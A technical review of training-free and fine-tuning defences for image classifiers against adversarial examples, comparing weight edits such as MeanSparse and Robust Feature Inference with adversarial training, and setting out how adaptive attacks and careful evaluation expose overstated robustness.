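Adding random noise to trained weights takes about as little computation as an edit can. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2018) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of small image classifiers, drawing new noise for each request. It reports that this increased resilience to attacks by as much as 74.2%, provided the attacker was trying to make the smallest possible change to the image.

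Much of the gain arises because the adversarial examples were made for the original network. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, so when noise shifts the boundary slightly, many of these examples end up back on the correct side. Croce and Hein leave FAB out of their tests of randomised models because it returns points on or very near the boundary. They instead average the gradient over 20 runs of the network at each PGD step. In all nine of their tests on randomised defences, robust accuracy was below the published figure, by more than ten points in seven of them. Adding noise once and keeping the result gives an ordinary fixed network, which can be attacked directly.

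Gradient concealment is a training-free layer designed to mislead gradient attacks. In *Gradient Concealment* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), each value x passing through the layer becomes

x + ε sin(wx), with ε = 10⁻⁸ and w = 10²⁰

Here ε is a constant in the formula, not the perturbation budget. The value changes by at most 10⁻⁸, but the slope is 1 + εw cos(wx), which can be as large as 10¹² and is about equally likely to be positive or negative. PGD and similar attacks multiply the network's gradient by this slope, so they move each pixel in an essentially random direction.

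On ImageNet, the layer raised the share of correctly classified images that survived a one-step attack at 8/255 by up to 63.41 percentage points, but that attack computed its gradient through the layer. An attacker can recover the original network's adversarial examples by computing gradients without the layer, then using the resulting images on the full network. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.5 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 0.5, so for most pixel values the layer's only effect is to corrupt the gradient.

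*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) has the narrower aim of protecting a classifier offered as an online service, where the attacker can't see the weights but can send up to 10,000 queries and read the scores. The service multiplies the logits by a new random number m for each query. This never changes the predicted class, so clean accuracy stays the same. An attacker who tries small changes to the input and keeps those that narrow the logit gap can no longer tell whether a change helped or m happened to be small.

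Against an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Square Attack normally succeeded on every image at a budget of 12.75/255. It succeeded on 59.85% with m between 0.5 and 10, and on 43.05% with m between 0.5 and 1,000. Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that repeated each query ten times and averaged the outputs. On a larger set of images, this raised the success rate from 40.48% to 55.48% for the narrow range of m, and from 36.34% to 42.53% for the wide one.

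Comparing queries by a ratio of logit differences would probably be a better attack than averaging. In the threat model, the service returns logits scaled by m, and m cancels out of the ratio. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, for example, the gap between first and second divided by the gap between first and third is 2/4, and after multiplying the logits by 7 it is 14/28. If the service returned probabilities, the attacker could take their logarithms first, although a very large m would round the small probabilities to zero.

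Dashtbani and colleagues state that the method does little against attackers who use only the predicted label, and it does nothing against an attacker who has the weights and can ignore m. The classifier itself is no more robust, though the method may still make attacks on an online service harder.

They also attacked AAA, a competing defence that changes the scores by a fixed rule. AAA makes the loss rise and fall repeatedly as the attacker gets closer to a wrong answer, which traps attacks that only move toward lower loss. Their Pendulum attack reverses direction after several failed attempts. It raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%, but it needed about 2,900 queries per successful image instead of 115.

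### Nine defences that adapt to each image

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each image or on the network's activations during classification. The table gives percentage robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, except in the second row, where the budget is 2/255.

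| What the defence does | Published | Re-tested | Same network without it | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Pulls activations towards a simpler reconstruction | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Perturbs the image to raise the loss for every class | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 8× |
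| Adjusts the image until altered copies get similar scores | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Corrects the image in one step, using a learned objective | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Adjusts the image until a trained detector finds it normal | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Makes altered copies match each other but not other images | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

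Four of the defences made an already robust network slightly worse. The generative model in the last row kept the largest gain, 33.7 points, but many adversarially trained networks do better without the extra computation.

The defence that raises confidence is the most similar to scaling W and b. It takes two gradient steps on the image to make the network more confident in the class it has already chosen, which doesn't move the decision boundary. Croce and colleagues therefore expected no gain in robustness. Under RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. Adversarial examples made for the undefended network reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases. The published figure of 79.2% came from attacks that relied on the network's scores.

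Croce and colleagues found that several research groups had made mistakes in copying adversarial examples from one network to another, which is a simple test. AutoAttack returns the original image by default when it fails, so if the undefended network is fairly robust, most of the images passed to the defended one are unmodified. The defence in the first row of the table had 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack's output, but 52.2% on the perturbations with the highest loss, including those that had failed against the undefended network.

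### Dummy classes and surrogate models

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even when gradients are usable, if its objective doesn't match the classifier's decision rule. Dummy-class defences add one dummy class for each real class, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. Training steers adversarial examples towards the dummy class paired with their correct class, and at inference the classifier maps that dummy class back to the real one.

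Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 4 for "dog". A standard attack has reached its goal, because "cat" no longer has the highest logit, but the classifier counts "dummy cat" as "cat" and still outputs "cat". To fool it, the attacker has to raise "dog" above both cat logits.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that pushes down both outputs and puts more weight on whichever is higher. It also rescales the logits to limit rounding errors. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the strongest dummy-class model kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of model kept 25.20% under AutoAttack and 10.55% under DAWA.

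These models need special training, but the same mistake is possible with an edited output layer. If an editor adds rows to W, merges classes or lets the classifier refuse to answer, the attack's loss has to match the final answer a user would receive.

Wang faced a different problem with Hybrid Prototype Mixing, because its guessed labels can switch abruptly during an attack and move the class centres. An early version used only batch-level centres and seemed robust. Wang found that this robustness was an artefact and that attacks guided by the original linear layer were very effective against it.

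The Mixed Surrogate Attack makes adversarial examples for two surrogates that stand in for the real model, then tries them on the real model. One surrogate is the network with its original linear layer. The other replaces the guessed labels with probabilities, so its centres move smoothly. Wang then runs Square Attack on the real model and reports the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. The gains Wang reports for Hybrid Prototype Mixing are those that remained under this test.

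The comparison still favours the new method because the unmodified network faces a direct white-box attack on its original linear layer, while every gradient used against Hybrid Prototype Mixing comes from a surrogate. Taking the lowest accuracy under any single attack is also a weaker test than AutoAttack's, which requires an image to survive every attack. If two attacks each leave 70% accuracy but succeed on different images, the share of images that survive both could be as low as 40%.

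### Why a fixed edit is easier to test, and how it can mislead

A fixed edit to W and b avoids most of these complications. The edited network is deterministic, keeps its architecture, and has gradients that are exact apart from rounding. The tester can therefore run AutoAttack on the edited weights without a surrogate, averaging, or code changes. Defences that react to the input, such as *Backdoor as Probe*, each need an attack built for them.

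The unedited network also provides an unusually good check on the attack's strength. Both networks use the same feature extractor, so a perturbation that moves an image's features deep into another class's region will often fool both. If the edited network appears much more robust when attacked directly, but adversarial examples made against the unedited network still fool it, the direct attack was too weak.

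Apart from the scale of the logits, the most likely sources of misleading results for a fixed edit are testing on adversarial examples made before the edit and choosing a setting by its robust accuracy on the test images. Some earlier studies took these shortcuts.

With many classes, an edit can also affect which targets AutoAttack tries. Two of its attacks target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. An edit that reorders the scores could move an easy target out of the top nine without making it harder to reach.

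### A test procedure for an edited model

The procedure below adapts the recommendations of Croce and colleagues to fixed weight edits. The tester applies every step to both the original and the edited network, using the same images and settings.

1. **Match the scale.** Divide the edited W and b by one positive constant so that the average gap between the top two logits on ordinary images equals the original network's. This changes no decisions. If accuracy under cross-entropy PGD falls as a result, part of the apparent gain came from masking.

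2. **Use a loss that ignores scale.** AutoAttack's ratio loss for a correct class y is −(z_y − z_rival) / (z_first − z_third), where z_rival is the highest logit among the other classes, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest logits overall. It requires at least three classes, and the targeted version four. For a two-class model, cross-entropy on logits divided by their own gap does the same job.

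3. **Run all of AutoAttack on the edited weights.** If the combined figure is higher than that of any single component, as in some of the results for Robust Feature Inference, there is an error in the test. For datasets with many classes, include the top nine wrong classes according to both networks.

4. **Transfer examples in both directions.** Save the highest-loss perturbation for each image, whether or not it succeeded, and try it on the other network. Any image that a transferred example fools should count as not robust, even if the direct attack failed.

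5. **Attack without gradients.** Run Square Attack, which uses scores, and RayS, which uses only labels. Attacks with less information should do worse than the white-box attacks. If one of them does better, the gradients are probably misleading.

6. **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker with no limit can make any image identical to one from another class. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, which can have only one label. True robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore can't exceed 10% at that budget, and at a budget of 1 it is zero unless the classifier gives every possible image the same answer. If the measured curve levels off above these limits, the attack is failing, and its results at 8/255 are suspect too.

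## What the edits cost in clean accuracy and how they compare with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier robust, so it is the standard for judging an edit. It lowers clean accuracy and takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. An edit avoids most of that computation, but it may lose more clean accuracy for each point of robustness gained, or add too little robustness to matter.

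### What adversarial training does to clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually give a new model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the same architecture reaches with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up the missing figure for the 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard and found an exact match for 90. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy these 90 lost. The last column averages all the robust models in each group, including those without an exact match.

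| Dataset and budget | Exact matches | Mean loss | Range of losses | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.92 | 2.18 to 15.76 | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.04 | 0.84 to 6.95 | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 13.96 | 6.90 to 21.52 | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | −0.39 to 20.51 | 46.69% |

For another 94 models, Bunzel used the ordinary accuracy of a related architecture. Including them hardly changes the ℓ∞ average for CIFAR-10, but it raises the CIFAR-100 average to 17.47 points. That figure is probably a mistake, because Bunzel compares the leading CIFAR-100 network with an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, the number used for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

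The ImageNet losses may be underestimated, because Bunzel took many of the accuracies for ordinarily trained models from older training recipes, which newer recipes have improved on. The loss has also shrunk over time, with the mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rising from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

A standard model has almost no robust accuracy at these budgets, so an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy is roughly its gain. Dividing the mean gain by the mean loss of clean accuracy shows that, under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training gains about 6.7 points of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on ImageNet and 2.3 on CIFAR-100.

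### Current results and training time

Large networks and long training produce the best results. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet models tested on the same 1,000 images with AutoAttack at 4/255. A ResNet-101 with 44.5 million weights had 71.0% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy, while Swin-L, a Transformer with 196.5 million weights, had 79.7% and 62.3%. The ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule.

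Swin-L was trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet, with three attack steps before each weight update. Each update therefore needed about four forward and backward passes instead of one, so the run took roughly as much computation as 1,200 epochs of ordinary training.

Single-step methods reduce this by using one gradient step to make each adversarial example. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods, for 100 epochs each and without extra data. The table shows results for a selection of these methods, averaged over three runs. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at the usual budget.

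| Method | Clean | Robust | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
| Plain single-step (FGSM) | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 30 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 48 minutes |

The last three rows are improved single-step methods. Pan and Yao conclude that such methods can match or surpass PGD training. The second row is the fairer comparison because it also used weight averaging, which averages the weights from successive training steps. Compared with that row, LIET is half a point less robust and takes just over a third of the time.

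The main risk of single-step training is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but suddenly loses almost all its robustness to stronger attacks. A method's results on familiar datasets don't show whether this will happen on others. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a PreActResNet-18 on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Two established single-step methods left the network with about 1.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

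SORA reached 84.88% clean and 35.54% robust accuracy. It compares the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the attacked image. If the two differ substantially, the loss is curving sharply and one long step may miss the worst perturbation, so SORA shortens the steps for the next batch. Single-step adversarial training already computes nearly everything this comparison needs, so SORA takes little extra time.

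### Why robust classifiers tend to be less accurate

The best-known argument for a trade-off comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes a hypothetical classification task with one feature that usually predicts the label and is hard to attack, and many weak features that are almost useless individually but predict the label almost perfectly when combined.

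Suppose each image has a class y, either +1 or −1. The strong feature equals y for 95% of images and −y for the rest. Each image also has 100 independent weak features, each normally distributed with mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches y only 62% of the time. The sum of the weak features has mean 30y and standard deviation 10, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time.

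An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 changes the weak features' means from 0.3y to −0.3y, so their sum is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which leaves its sign unchanged. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No combination of the features does much better. Suppose the attacker shifts only the weak features of an image of class +1. If its strong feature is right, the result is indistinguishable from an ordinary image of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier must give both the same answer. The strong feature is right in 95% of each class and wrong in 5%, so classifying the rare ordinary images correctly means misclassifying the common attacked ones. A classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary images therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, which is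 19% at 99% clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error (ordinary mistakes) and boundary error (correct answers that an attacker can change). In these terms, the choice is between the sum of the weak features, with 0.1% natural error and 99.7% boundary error, and the strong feature, with 5% natural error and no boundary error.

More training data would not remove the trade-off in this example, because the most accurate classifier is fragile. Deleting the weak features would make the classifier robust and lower its clean accuracy by 4.9 points, if there were a strong feature to keep. Standard networks don't seem to have a feature that survives attacks at the usual budgets.

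A shortage of data could nonetheless explain part of the loss in real networks. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. With few labelled examples, robust accuracy lags behind ordinary accuracy, and the gap grows with d. They prove that unlabelled points can close this gap. The learner uses a first classifier to guess the labels of these points, then fits a second classifier to the guesses. The number of points needed grows only with the square root of d.

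Adversarial training may also sacrifice more clean accuracy than robustness requires. Wang and colleagues identified the training images on which a tenth of the usual perturbation budget was enough to fool the network. Reducing the perturbations on these images during training hardly changed robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Compared with PGD training on a ResNet-18, their full method, which also adds a second term to the loss, raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%.

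*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) objects to the usual definition of robust error, which requires a model to give the same answer for every perturbation within the budget, even when the perturbation changes the true class probabilities. These replies suggest that the trade-off is less fixed than the feature example implies, but it persists in practice. Every exactly matched CIFAR-100 model in Bunzel's comparison lost at least 6.9 points.

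### Setting the balance before or after training

TRADES sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy with a weight λ. For two classes, with a score f(x) whose sign is the prediction, it minimises

E[ φ(f(x)y) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ],

where φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The first term rewards agreement between the score and the true label. The second rewards agreement between the scores of the original and attacked images and doesn't use the label. In Zhang and colleagues' own example, a very large λ gives the most accurate classifier and a very small one gives a classifier that always returns the same answer.

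Changing λ requires retraining, and increasing robustness further can greatly lower clean accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a WideResNet-28-10, PGD training gave 87.49% clean and 50.96% robust accuracy, while TRADES gave 85.35% and 51.88%. Compared with PGD training, TRADES gained only 0.43 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost.

Conditional training lets the user change the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training. *FLOAT* (2023) trains one network on both ordinary and adversarial images while adding noise of adjustable strength to its weights. The user then sets the noise strength to favour one kind of accuracy or the other. The adversarial model soups of Rebuffi and colleagues offer a similar choice through a learned token. In both cases, the user can only choose from a range that adversarial training has already created.

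Training-free methods also have settings, such as the number of directions to keep or the width of the range to block. These settings are easier to change than those of adversarial training, but for a standard model they cover a much narrower range of robust accuracy.

### Training-free methods side by side

The table lists the main results for methods that need no gradient training of the weights. The last column is the gain in robust accuracy divided by the loss in clean accuracy. All perturbation budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack.

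| Method and base model | Dataset, budget | Attack | Clean, % | Robust, % | Gain per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard models** | | | | | |
| Robust Feature Inference, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps | 95.28 → 88.53 | 1.02 → 4.35 | 0.49 |
| MeanSparse, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | APGD | 94.36 → 93.61 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MeanSparse, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | APGD | 94.36 → 93.61 | 4.86 → 14.52 | 12.9 |
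| Averaging in 10% of a robust network, ViT-B16 | ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD, 40 steps | 82.64 → 78.56 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.002 |
| NNrepair, output layer, small network | Digits, 0.05 | FGSM, made before the repair | 97.87 → 94.73 | 28.37 → 38.77 | 3.3 |
| Backdoor as Probe, CLIP | 16 datasets, 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps | 63.6 → 61.1 | 1.0 → 52.3 | 20.5 |
| R-Adapt, CLIP | 16 datasets, 4/255 | Cross-entropy APGD | 69.8 → 66.2 | 0.0 → 48.4 | 13.4 |
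| **Adversarially trained models** | | | | | |
| Robust Feature Inference, ResNet-18 (TRADES) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps | 81.22 → 80.68 | 51.93 → 53.50 | 2.9 |
| Robust Feature Inference, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 87.03 → 87.01 | 49.25 → 50.75 | 75 |
| Robust Feature Inference, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 92.44 → 92.33 | 67.31 → 67.29 | No gain |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.68 → 93.63 | 73.71 → 75.28 | 31 |
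| MeanSparse, Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 78.92 → 78.86 | 59.56 → 62.12 | 43 |
| MixedNUTS, robust and standard networks | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Adapted AutoAttack | 75.2 → 83.1 | 42.7 → 41.8 | Gains clean accuracy |

Only some of these rows are comparable. The two MeanSparse rows for a standard ResNet-18 describe the same edited network, but the ratio is 12.9 at an attack budget of 2/255 and 0.01 at 8/255. The Backdoor as Probe result uses an even smaller budget, at which the standard ResNet-18 keeps 49% accuracy without any edit. NNrepair's attacked images were generated before the repair, so its ratio doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who knows the new weights. R-Adapt's figure depends on an attack that may have been too weak for the modified model.

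Very high ratios also need careful interpretation. The ResNet-50's ratio of 75 comes from a clean loss of 0.02 points, which is two of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. One more misclassified image would have reduced the ratio to 50. When the clean loss is this small, the absolute gain in robustness is more informative.

The table has no row for replacing the output weights with class averages because no result for that edit is clearly training-free. The closest result is for Wang's plain distance-based classifier, which lowered both clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet.

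### Standard models

At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, neither tested edit makes a standard ResNet-18 as robust as a classifier that always predicts the same class. Half an hour of single-step adversarial training gives the same architecture 48.64% robust accuracy. Robust Feature Inference gains 0.49 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, compared with about 6.7 for adversarial training.

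Editing a standard model makes more sense than adversarial training if the attacker can make only tiny changes and most inputs are not under attack. Amini and colleagues report enough results to work out when this holds for one architecture, ResNet-18. Their adversarially trained model has 84.59% accuracy on clean inputs, 81.10% when an attacker can change inputs by up to 1/255, and 77.72% at 2/255. The edited standard model has 93.61%, 56.36% and 14.52% respectively.

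Suppose an attacker manipulates a fraction q of the images. A model's overall accuracy is then (1 − q) times its clean accuracy plus q times its robust accuracy. At 1/255, the edited model has the highest overall accuracy when q is between 9% and 27%. Below that range the unedited model is the most accurate, and above it the adversarially trained model is. At 2/255 the range narrows to between 7% and 12%, and at 3/255 or above the edited model is not the best at any value of q.

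This calculation weights every mistake equally. In a security setting, one successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, which favours adversarial training. An attacker who can exceed 2/255 also has a strong incentive to do so.

### Adversarially trained models

The results are better for models that are already robust. In Bunzel's data, the most robust model in each of the four groups is an adversarially trained network with MeanSparse added.

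MeanSparse's gains of 1.6 to 2.6 points on leading networks are comparable to recent progress in training methods. Wang and colleagues compared training methods for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PGD training with weight averaging had 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy. Their own method, the best of the newer ones, had 82.76% and 51.65%, a gain of about 1.8 points in robust accuracy and a loss of 0.7 points in clean accuracy.

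MeanSparse blocks some gradients, so Amini and colleagues also designed an attack that tries to avoid changing the values MeanSparse would block. With the stronger of their two settings, the edit had raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's accuracy under 50 steps of PGD from 51.56% to 55.50%. The adaptive attack lowered this to 55.26%, leaving most of the gain. However, the attack was fairly short and gradient-based, so it doesn't settle how much of the gain is real.

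The edit can slightly reduce accuracy under weak attacks. With the same setting, accuracy fell from 81.10% to 79.60% at a perturbation size of 1/255 but rose from 11.97% to 15.44% at 16/255. Someone who expects only very small perturbations would therefore do better without the edit.

Output-layer edits give smaller robustness gains. Robust Feature Inference raised one ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.5 points but did not improve the strongest model that Singh and colleagues tested. Its advantage is simplicity, since it changes only the output layer's weight matrix W.

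MixedNUTS is instead useful for recovering clean accuracy from a robust model. On CIFAR-10, it has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 models in Bunzel's ℓ∞ group.

### Savings in computation and data

Making an edit takes little time compared with adversarial training. On an A100 GPU, MeanSparse's single pass through the training images took about 100 seconds for each of two large WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and about an hour and a half for each of two large ImageNet networks. Adversarially training a much smaller network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 took Amini and colleagues about six hours on the same kind of GPU.

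Testing an edit can take longer than making it. Amini and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to evaluate each ResNet-18 and tried eight settings of MeanSparse, or about two hours and 40 minutes in total. Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with single-step adversarial training in 30 to 50 minutes. The two groups may have used different GPUs, but for a small network on CIFAR-10, a careful search for the best edit could take longer than adversarial training. Editing saves much more time on networks that take days or weeks to train.

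Edits also need less data. Singh and colleagues used only 100 images per class for their Tiny ImageNet statistics, whereas adversarial training usually needs the full labelled training set. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models in Bunzel's comparison also used extra data, though 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used none.

For adversarially trained base models, these savings apply only to the last step. Adversarial training has already made the network robust, and the edit adds a point or two to that result. A user who downloads such a network avoids the earlier training whether or not they edit it.

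### Adversarial fine-tuning as a middle option

A downloaded robust model may not have the right classes. Adversarial fine-tuning adapts it to a new task by briefly continuing adversarial training on new images. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned a robust Swin Transformer on Caltech256 for 40 epochs. The table gives the training time on one A100 GPU.

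| What they trained | Ordinary images | PGD, 7 steps | Single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 2.3 hours | 13.5 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Output layer only | 0.7 hours | 12.0 hours | 2.3 hours |

With PGD, training only the output layer cut training time by just 11%. Most of the computation goes to generating the adversarial examples, because each attack step has to pass through the entire network however few weights are trained. Across several datasets, switching to a single-step attack cut training time to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.39 points at 8/255.

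Catastrophic overfitting was not a problem at that budget, even with the simplest single-step attack. Zhao and Bagchi attribute this to the robust starting weights. When they trained only the output layer, catastrophic overfitting didn't occur even at a budget of 32/255.

Training only the output layer also worked surprisingly well. With a single-step attack at 8/255, it gave 86.74% clean accuracy and 52.21% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 77.87% and 50.13% for training the whole network. Adding small trainable modules called adapters gave 86.92% and 56.86% in 3.3 hours. AutoAttack would probably lower the robust accuracies, since most of Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 networks lost between four and seven points when tested with AutoAttack instead of ten-step PGD.

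These results depend on starting from robust weights. On standard models, neither adversarially training only the output layer nor briefly fine-tuning the whole network has worked well, so fine-tuning is a way to reuse robustness from an earlier training run.

### When an edit is the reasonable choice

Someone who already has an adversarially trained model and wants slightly more robustness should try an edit before training further. MeanSparse has the best results, and a user who can change only the output weights can try Robust Feature Inference. With either method, the user should choose the edit's setting on images outside the test set and run AutoAttack on both the original and edited models. If the edited model is no better, the user can keep the original.

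If the robust model makes too many mistakes on ordinary images, MixedNUTS is a better choice than either edit, as long as the user can run two networks.

Editing is a poor way to make a standard model withstand attacks at the usual perturbation budgets. If the task uses ImageNet's classes, the user can download a robust model. For other classes, a few hours of single-step fine-tuning from robust weights should achieve far more than any edit tested so far. If no suitable robust model exists, the remaining option is adversarial training from scratch, which may take less than an hour for a small network.

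For users who can neither train nor replace their standard model, an edit may help against perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255. At 8/255, they should assume that an attacker who has the weights can still fool the edited model on almost any image.
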